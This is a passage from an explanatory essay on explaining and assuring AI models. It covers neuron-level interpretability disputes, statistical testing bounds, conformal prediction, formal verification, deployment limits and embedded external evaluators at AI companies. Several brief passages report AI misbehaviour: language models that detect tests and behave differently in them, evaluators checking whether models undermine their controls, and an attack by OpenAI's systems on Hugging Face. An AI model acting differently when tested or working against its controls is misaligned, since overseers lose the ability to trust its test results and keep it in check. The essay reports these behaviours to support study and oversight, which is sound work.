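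DeGrave and colleagues found the same weakness in their own external test. On x-rays from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the x-ray beam, so a COVID-19 detector might use either as a shortcut and still score as well. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, and that external testing alone may not reveal a bad model.

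Testing also costs money. With 39 pneumonia cases, the Indiana test could only place the network's true score between about 0.75 and 0.89, a range from mediocre to good. At Indiana's rate of pneumonia, collecting 400 cases would take about 39,000 labelled x-rays. A small hospital won't do that for every product it buys, let alone repeat it whenever it changes scanners.

Explanations can make it easier to find the cases that need testing. DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps to decide where to look, then confirmed their suspicion by swapping the markers, which is an ordinary test of behaviour. Ghassemi also favours using explanations to audit models, but doubts their value to a doctor with a single patient. On safety, the best conclusion seems to be that a hospital can use a model nobody can explain if it has tested the right cases, but that those cases are harder to identify without some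 idea of what the model relies on.

### Safe use and fair treatment

Good test results leave open whether a person affected by a model's decision is owed an explanation. Safety depends on how often and how badly a model goes wrong, which tests on enough of the right cases can measure. Fair treatment also depends on what an organisation owes to the individual, and the model may have been wrong about that person.

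The car-loan lender can prove that its estimates are accurate across 2,000 borrowers and still refuse an applicant by mistake. This could happen if the bureau counted one search as four credit enquiries. The applicant can't point out the mistake without knowing that enquiries mattered. Patients who take lithium agree to it and stand to benefit, whereas the applicant never chose the model, and the lender gets most of the benefit from its accuracy.

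London argues that testing protects people from arbitrary power because it stops organisations from using a model for whatever they like. Testing protects an applicant from an untested model, but not from an error in their own file.

Durán and Jongsma say that a reliable result justifies a belief but doesn't by itself justify acting on it. In their example, a program predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both say they are putting safety first. The parents need to hear how the doctor weighed the risks, which the doctor can tell them without understanding the program. An explanation of the program wouldn't show them which doctor is right.

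*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (2024) raises the concern that opaque models will bring back paternalism, in which doctors decide and patients comply. Durán and Jongsma argue that this danger comes from offering a single recommendation, and that a system could instead rank several treatments for doctor and patient to discuss. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear them.

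The reply works only when a person makes the decision after seeing the model's output, because that person can give their own reasons. If the lender automatically refuses everyone the model scores above 10 percent, no loan officer has weighed the application, and the only reasons for the refusal are those behind the model's score.

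## How much of a large model can be explained today

How well a lender could state those reasons depends on how much of its model anyone can explain. In October 2026, researchers who were counting different things put the explainable share of large language models at anywhere from about 90 percent to less than 0.01 percent.

### Early counts

In 2023, studying single neurons looked like an unpromising way to explain language models. Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. An OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons automatically found about 1.7 percent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, cites both figures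 in his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he argues that the field drew the wrong lesson from results like these.

Most researchers concluded that they should study features instead. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024. Amodei guessed that there might be a billion or more in total, which would mean that 3 percent or less had been found. Before training an autoencoder, researchers choose how many features it can list, so the 30 million figure partly reflects how much computing power they chose to use.

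Counting features doesn't show how much of a model's activity they miss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a model predicts text when its activity at one layer is replaced with the best available autoencoder's version of it. The model usually became as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Following a circuit through such features requires making the replacement at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

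### Why superposition may have been a misreading

Cammarata's essay, which IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) dates to 15 October, argues against superposition, the idea that a network represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Superposition is the main reason researchers stopped using individual neurons as the units for explaining a model. If it does occur, many other combinations of concepts would have worked almost as well, so knowing one of a neuron's concepts tells a researcher almost nothing about the others.

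Cammarata helped establish this view and now thinks he and others misread the evidence. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model. Its most famous puzzling neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

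Another piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature appeared to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, which they took to mean that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. But no later neuron reads that combination. The two never showed another circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of none published by anyone else.

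Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been interpretable, so he also trained new versions with architectural changes since introduced to help deep networks learn. He kept the model size and training data the same. With these changes, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars of all kinds, where a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition were the explanation for uninterpretable neurons, the smallest networks should instead have had the strangest mixtures of concepts.

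This is the best evidence in the essay, because the small networks could easily have come out tangled, but it comes from an image model much smaller than the language models now in use. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, another old image model, with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which its activity varies most. The components explained the network more completely, and people in a user study understood them better. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's architecture too, since it is even older than InceptionV1, but changing the architecture would not necessarily have the same effect there.

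### How a neuron acquires several jobs

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function and gains related ones during training, which can lead to others in turn. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had combined the letters and the phrase at random.

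Someone checking a model could identify a neuron's other functions much more easily under recursive generalization than under superposition. Suppose a neuron in a lender's language model detects that an applicant has just moved house. Under recursive generalization, it might also have come to detect a change-of-address form, and then a request to redirect mail. An analyst who knew the first function could think of the others and test for them. Under superposition, the neuron might also respond to diabetes or Tuesdays, which the analyst would have no way to guess.

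One weakness of the hypothesis is that an imaginative person can find a connection between almost any two things. The evidence is stronger when researchers watch the neuron during training and see it respond to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports finding the pattern everywhere he has looked, including in the messiest neurons of a retrained InceptionV1.

The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons can output strongly positive or strongly negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each direction, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

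The figure depends on choices that Cammarata describes. An auditor has to decide how strong an activation must be to count, since a neuron that fires strongly for the Titanic also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines. The auditor also has to decide whether closely related things, such as similar idioms in two languages, count as one. A tool can also report jobs that a neuron doesn't have. Cammarata's tool listed several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it examined only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. The figure is best read as a rough number. Cammarata left it out of a draft and put it back because early reviewers wanted at least an approximate one.

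### What Goodfire measured

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), has firmer numbers. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to only a few of them. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent check.

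The researchers first tested how many neurons matter for each token. They kept the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, or prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent, which suggests that its predictions did not depend mainly on the weaker activations.

How much a 2.9 percent rise in loss matters depends on where the loss started. In an invented example, a model's loss is 2.0, and 1.7 of this comes from the unpredictability of text, which no model could remove. The rise adds 0.058, which increases the remaining loss from 0.3 to 0.358, or by about a fifth. Bushnaq makes a related point about autoencoders, that the same rise in loss is a much bigger setback for a good model than for a poor one. Even so, the result compares well with earlier work, because Tigges and colleagues cut activations in every layer, while the autoencoders of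 2024 did serious damage at a single layer.

The researchers next examined what each neuron does when it fires strongly. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later parts of the network used its output, then grouped firings with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. But one neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, and the researchers accept that some neurons have several distinct functions.

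AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways.

In the detection test, a language model was given a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This comparison is easy because random passages seldom resemble what the neuron detects. A description of the Colorado neuron should also distinguish Colorado from similar subjects, such as Utah.

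A 5 percent error rate also matters more when the event is rare. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires. It would also wrongly flag 4,995 of the others, so fewer than 2 percent of its positive answers would be right. The real errors may be distributed differently, but a hospital that wanted to know when a rarely used neuron had affected a diagnosis would need a much lower false-alarm rate than a 5 percent overall error rate guarantees.

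The simulation test is harder to pass. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. They then had a language model estimate from the description how strongly the neuron would have fired on each token, and used those estimates in place of the neuron's real activity. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible substitute could have undone. The description worked where the neuron fired strongly, but the researchers found that both the neuron's influence and the precision of their descriptions fell as the firing got weaker.

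Finally, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text meant to activate the neurons. This text activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify what the neurons respond to, because a description that only summarised known examples would be unlikely to produce text that activates the neurons more strongly than those examples do.

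### Two outside checks

Two weeks later, researchers outside Goodfire reached a similar view of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to a model's output. Each neuron has one fixed pattern, which the model scales by how strongly the neuron fires and adds to the activity that later layers take as input. A neuron can therefore fire in response to many different triggers and still have a single effect.

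For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John". It fires on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the Gospel of John. An automated description of the neuron's triggers doesn't mention John. A rater in 2023 who saw only the triggers could reasonably have given this neuron a very low score.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A developer who wanted to correct a model's false belief about a drug might be able to interpret all the neurons involved but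 still have to edit many of them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same researchers, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, such as the plain probes that had beaten sparse autoencoders. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without labels or extra training. Using neurons, the researchers also found that most of the methods they tested for removing dangerous knowledge from a model seem to hide it instead.

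The other check was less favourable to Goodfire. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, pointed out that all the companion paper's figures on weak activations came from one model. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss every time.

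Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose steeply. The same thing happened in the other three families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every token:

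| Family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one minute per neuron, a person would need almost 4,800 hours to check how the largest Gemma 3 model produced a single token. In practice, agents would write the neuron descriptions once and reuse them, but the person would still have to work out how 286,000 neurons together produced that token, then repeat this for the next token.

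The group also counted the neurons in Goodfire's own model again. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which processes every token, fully switched on and didn't count it. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs to keep 12 percent. Most activations are still dispensable under either rule.

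Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but this may be partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

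### How 90 percent and 0.01 percent can both be right

Researchers disagreed about the essay before either of these checks appeared. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. According to IBTimes UK, he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far.

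None of them is hostile to the field. Potts had called its pace of innovation "incredible" a year earlier. His remark about a hunch predates the companion paper and applies more to the preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B than to the experiments that followed. Hilton's objection still applies after those experiments, because they tested descriptions of individual neurons and Hilton was talking about how the whole model works.

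The share of a network's neurons that researchers have described can be far larger than the share of its connections they have explained. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons, and each neuron in the first layer connects to every neuron in the second, for a total of a million connections. If a team writes good descriptions for 900 neurons in each layer and works out what 100 of the connections contribute, it has described 90 percent of the neurons and explained 0.01 percent of the connections. Hilton may have reached the figure some other way, but the two numbers can both be correct.

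In real studies too, the share of a model that can be explained depends heavily on the unit used. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for individual weights held up for only 0.4 percent of the weights they sampled in Pythia-70m. Circuit tracing gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

Good descriptions of a model's parts can also leave out which part affects a particular answer. In 2026, Anthropic researchers in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when the researchers reversed its effect. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed related to blue. An analyst with only the short descriptions would have had to guess which one produced the answer.

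Small errors in the descriptions could also accumulate. Suppose an analyst uses them to work through a model one layer at a time, and each layer's result is right with probability p, provided that the previous layer's was. After n layers the chance that everything is still right is pⁿ. These figures are hypothetical and don't describe any particular model:

| Chance of getting each layer right | After 10 layers | After 64 layers |
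|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 94% |
| 99% | 90% | 53% |
| 97% | 74% | 14% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1% |

An analyst who is right 97 percent of the time at each step would, in most cases, lose track of the model's computation well before the last layer. Because errors compound, descriptions that are good enough for single neurons could be useless for predicting a decision.

Real networks may tolerate more error than the calculation suggests. It treats any mistake as fatal, but a slightly wrong activation in one layer often makes no difference in the next. Goodfire's test provides some evidence of this. It removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts at every layer, and the errors didn't build up into a collapse. However, those were the activations the model could most easily do without. The simulation test replaced strong activations, but it measured the damage from only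 one neuron at a time. Nobody has yet shown what happens to a large model when descriptions replace thousands of its strongly firing neurons at once.

Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that his results are not a full solution and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. On present evidence, researchers can describe most neurons in several large models fairly well when those neurons fire strongly, but can explain how the neurons combine only in scattered cases. An applicant who wants to know why a language model refused a loan needs an explanation of how the neurons combine.

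### Plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A description can also be convincing without being informative. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans in the usual way. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The usual analysis did not correct for the number of points tested. If researchers test 10,000 points in a scan at the customary 5 percent threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

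*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that methods for explaining AI models can find seemingly meaningful patterns in a network that has learned nothing. The researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. They then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns of activity that matched whether the review was positive. Many patterns passed the 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's activity, also predicted the reviewers' opinions better than chance. Random weights scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

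Correcting for the number of comparisons accounts for the chance matches but doesn't solve the problem with the probe, which found real information that the network hadn't learned to compute. Other methods have similar problems. Researchers have found apparently interpretable features by running sparse autoencoders on random networks, and circuit-search methods have produced explanations of random networks too.

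The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then reporting how much better the explanation does on the real network. When its researchers did this for probes, some of the apparent discoveries disappeared and many of the others shrank. The check can take little computation. If the real network's result beats those of all 20 random networks, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent.

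Goodfire's simulation test would hold up better under this comparison than its detection test. A neuron with random weights will still fire for some words more than others, and an agent might describe those words well enough to predict when it fires. Success in the detection test therefore doesn't prove that a neuron does anything useful. In the simulation test, a random network can't predict text, so switching off one of its neurons does almost no damage that a description could repair. Tigges and colleagues also compared neurons with random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons.

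A harder problem is that several explanations can fit a model equally well. Suppose a larger version of the lender's model has a neuron A that switches on for people who have just moved and are looking for credit, and a neuron C that switches on for people with heavy debts. Either neuron is enough to cause a refusal, and one applicant meets both conditions. One analyst switches off C, leaves A on, and finds that the model still refuses. Another gets the same result by switching off A and leaving C on. Each has found a small circuit that fully accounts for the decision, but the analysts would give the applicant different reasons. Only switching off both neurons at once shows that the applicant would have to fix both problems.

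Real networks contain many redundant paths. In exhaustive searches of toy networks, researchers have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even when they required each circuit to reproduce the behaviour faithfully and to be as small as possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, or run further interventions that could rule some out. Those who believe that a network follows one true algorithm still need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

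### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test of an explanation is to predict what the model will do from the explanation alone. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than they could learn by reading the prompt. This standard is harder to meet than it sounds, because some behaviour is obvious from the prompt. When a prompt mentions Denver, anyone can predict that a Colorado neuron will fire and that the model will write about Colorado, so a correct prediction is very weak evidence that the explanation is good.

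The post therefore asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing less familiar ones, such as patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense strings, odd sequences known to make models malfunction, the standing instructions that developers give their models, and jailbreaks. If descriptions written from ordinary text still predict a model's behaviour on these, Cammarata's case becomes much stronger. If they don't, the 90 percent figure applies to ordinary text, where people least need an explanation.

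The group that tested the 23 models is preparing a study of the 90 percent figure, in which it will label neurons independently. Researchers could also extend Goodfire's simulation test from one neuron to 100, then to a whole layer, then to several layers. If the damage to the model grew only in proportion to the number of neurons replaced, Hilton's figure would start to look too pessimistic. If the model stopped working after a few layers, the descriptions would be leaving out something essential about how neurons combine.

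A lender could run a version of the test without settling any theoretical questions. Suppose it uses a language model to assess written applications and collects 400 new ones, of which 100 are unusual. Three groups of analysts predict the model's decisions without running it. One group gets only the applications, another also gets descriptions of the neurons that fired and their connections, and the third gets the same material with the descriptions shuffled among the neurons. If the groups predict 340, 380 and 340 decisions correctly, the descriptions contain information about the model. If all three get 340 right, the descriptions may be true but don't help the analysts predict decisions. The lender should focus on the results for the 100 unusual applications, because it can already see from its records how the model treats ordinary ones.

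## What can be assured without an explanation

A lender whose analysts can't predict its model's decisions still has to decide whether to use the model. It can look for assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use, in methods that don't require anyone to understand how the model works. Some of these methods offer mathematically sound guarantees, but each guarantee covers less than people tend to assume and depends on conditions that a hospital or bank has to check for itself.

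### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a hospital tries out a scan-reading model on n patients and finds no serious mistakes. The model may still make them, but the result limits how often. If the model fails on a fraction p of patients, it handles any one patient correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, such a clean run is very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent, so the largest failure rate the hospital can't rule out is the solution of

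(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, the hospital can say with 95 percent confidence that the model's failure rate is below 1 percent. The 95 percent means that a model that failed on 1 percent or more of patients would have less than a one in 20 chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

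Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 test cases without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. A hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year would need 60 years to collect 3 million. If the model fails once during the test, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.

The cases also have to be independent and come from the same mix of patients the model will be used on. Three thousand scans of 300 patients, ten of each, provide much less evidence than scans of 3,000 patients, because if one patient's anatomy causes the model to make an error, it will do so in all ten scans. Even a test with no errors can provide little evidence about a small group. If 60 of the 3,000 patients are children, the upper limit on the error rate for children is 3/60, or 5 percent.

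A test with no failures is also weaker evidence after repeated attempts. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of a model on 3,000 fresh cases each, and every version has a true failure rate of one in a thousand. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing every case, so there is a 64 percent chance that the vendor will have at least one perfect result to show customers.

The bound applies to one fixed version of a model. A lender that makes 200,000 loans a year and retrains every 13 weeks has about 50,000 loans per version. Even if none of them went wrong, the lender could rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000. It would also have replaced the version before most of the bad loans came to light.

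The bound also does not apply when someone is looking for a failure. A fraudster needs only one application that fools the model, and can keep trying until one does. Some language models also detect tests and behave differently in them. Testing is therefore a good way to establish failure rates of one in hundreds or thousands on ordinary cases, but a claim of one in a million needs other evidence.

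### Conformal prediction

A doctor can't tell from a low average failure rate which of today's scans are doubtful. Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers for each case, with longer lists when the model's prediction is less certain, and guarantees how often the lists include the right answer. The simplest version uses some of the labelled data to train the model and the rest to calibrate the lists.

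1. Set aside n labelled cases that nobody used in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q. (If that position is beyond the last score, list every label.)
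4. For each new case, list every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

The right label will then be on the list with probability at least 1 − α.

For example, a hospital might calibrate on nine scans and accept a miss rate of 20 percent. The sorted scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.90. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth score, 0.62, and the hospital lists every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. For a new scan, the model gives pneumonia 0.48, no disease 0.41 and fluid on the lung 0.11, so the list contains both pneumonia and no disease. For another scan, the model gives pneumonia 0.90, so the list contains only pneumonia.

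If the new scan comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when the scores are sorted. The right label is on the list whenever that score is among the first eight, which happens 80 percent of the time. This holds for any model, however opaque or poor, although a poor model produces long lists that are little use to a doctor.

The guarantee is an average, taken partly over which scans happen to be used for calibration. With only nine scans, there is about a 7 percent chance that the hospital's threshold will cover fewer than 60 percent of future patients. With 1,000 scans, coverage would almost always be between 77 and 83 percent.

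The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose a hospital with a 90 percent guarantee sees 900 adults and 100 children, and the right answer is on the list for 846 of the adults (94 percent) but only 54 of the children (54 percent). The guarantee is still met, because the list is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. The hospital can fix this by calibrating separately for children, if it thinks to do so and has enough labelled scans of them, but it can't do this for every possible group. Statisticians have proved that, without further assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient unless it gives lists too long to be useful.

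Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new scan's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that produces noisier images, and 35 percent of new scans now score above 0.62, so coverage falls to 65 percent. The software still produces lists of normal length, and nothing in the procedure warns anyone. If the hospital knows how its mix of patients has changed, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Reweighting doesn't help when the same image now indicates a different diagnosis, as it might when a new disease arrives.

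### What a proof can cover

Formal verification tries to prove that a model's outputs have a specified property for every input in some range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. A program either proves the property, finds an input for which it fails, or runs out of time.

The invented lender's eight-number model is small enough to check by hand. The lender wants to be sure that the model approves everyone with at most two recent enquiries, at least one year at their address and a debt share of no more than 40 percent. For these applicants, neuron A outputs at most 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and neuron B outputs at most 10 × 0.4 − 2 = 2. The total is therefore at most 0.3 × 2 − 3.3 = −2.7, so the default risk is at most 6.3 percent, below the cut-off of 10 percent. The proof covers every debt share up to 40 percent, including values nobody would have tested, and it doesn't require knowing what the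 neurons represent.

With more layers, this method of tracking ranges allows for values that can't occur. Suppose one neuron outputs the share of income spent on debts and another outputs the share left over. The two always add up to 100 percent, but a program that tracks only each neuron's range has to allow for a total as high as 200 percent. It may then fail to prove a true statement about the model.

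The exact alternative is to consider each combination of neurons being on or off separately. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number, so verification programs try to rule out huge blocks of them at once. They can handle networks of about this size. In a well-known set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. Researchers have proved that most of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a defined range of distances and speeds.

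VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verification programs, has used networks ranging from these up to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The questions about VGG-16 ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel slightly, and a proof about one pixel covers very little of what anyone would want to know about an image classifier. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16.

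Verification is limited by the need to define the property mathematically, as well as by the size of the network. A hospital can ask for proof that a diagnosis won't change if each pixel changes by less than 1 percent, but not for proof that the model finds tumours, because nobody has a mathematical definition of which images show one. A network proved stable in this way can still give wrong diagnoses. The proof also depends on the network running with the same arithmetic as in the proof, which rounding on real chips can violate, and on the verification program having no bugs. VNN-COMP, a competition for such programs, penalises a wrong verdict much more heavily than it rewards a right one.

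Formal verification works best on small networks with a few measured inputs, so it suits many credit models better than models that process scans or text. A lender could use it to prove that extra debt never lowers an applicant's estimated risk.

### Limiting what mistakes can cost

An organisation that can't show a model to be safe enough can still restrict how it uses the model. In a silent trial, a hospital runs the model on its current patients, hides the output from doctors and later compares it with their diagnoses. No patient is exposed to the model's mistakes, and the test uses the hospital's own scanners and case mix. But a silent trial can't show how doctors will behave once they see the output, so that has to be tested in a clinical trial. A lender can check only part of its model's record, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

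Staged release lets a model's output affect a few people first, then more. It limits the harm from faults that show up quickly, provided that each stage includes enough people to reveal them. A manager who moves to the next stage after a week without failures may have learned almost nothing about how often the model fails. If it fails on one patient in 500, for example, there is an 82 percent chance of no failures among the first 100 patients, and a 14 percent chance of none among the next 1,000.

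Once the model is in full use, staff can monitor it for drift, meaning gradual changes in its inputs or performance. Suppose they check 500 answers a week, usually find mistakes in 10, and investigate whenever they find 20 or more. Chance will cause a false alarm about once in six years. If the mistake rate doubles, they will find 20 or more about half the time, so they will probably notice within two or three weeks.

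Checking 500 answers a week is expensive, and many organisations would rather watch the inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of images. That would quickly detect a switch to a new scanner, but not a recession in which applicants default more often even though they look the same on paper as they did last year.

Referral sends a model's uncertain predictions to a person. It relies on the model's mistakes being concentrated among those predictions and on the person doing better, and neither is certain. The pneumonia networks that had learned to recognise the hospital could give confident predictions for a bad reason, and reviewers don't always correct a model's errors.

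A conformal prediction guarantee that holds across all cases may not hold for those left after referral. Suppose a hospital has a 90 percent guarantee and has a doctor read every scan whose list contains more than one label. If 400 of 1,000 scans have longer lists, and all of those lists include the right label, the guarantee requires only 500 of the other 600 to be right. One in six of the scans that no doctor reads could then have the wrong label, so the hospital would need to test those cases separately.

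Caps limit what a system may do without a person's approval. If a lender lets its model approve no more than 100 loans a day, of up to $9,000 each, it can lend at most $900,000 a day by mistake, whatever is wrong with the model. This is the only limit described so far that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Banks limit automated trading for the same reason. But separate software has to enforce the cap, and someone has to notice the problem. If staff catch a fault within ten working days, at most $9 million is at risk. Bad loans might take six months to show up, by which time the lender could have issued more than $110 million of them. A cap on lending also doesn't protect people the model wrongly refuses.

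### Outside inspection

All this evidence is only as reliable as the people who collect and report it, and a bank that rents a language model gets most of it from the developer. Outside evaluators used to see such models mainly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may already have been using the model internally for months, and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which tests models for deception, says that testing shortly before release could not have caught the problem behind an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

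In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, and access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there by invitation. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

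OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes something narrower, in which four organisations each have a defined task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.
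- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because employees tell assessors what they're missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment,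 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

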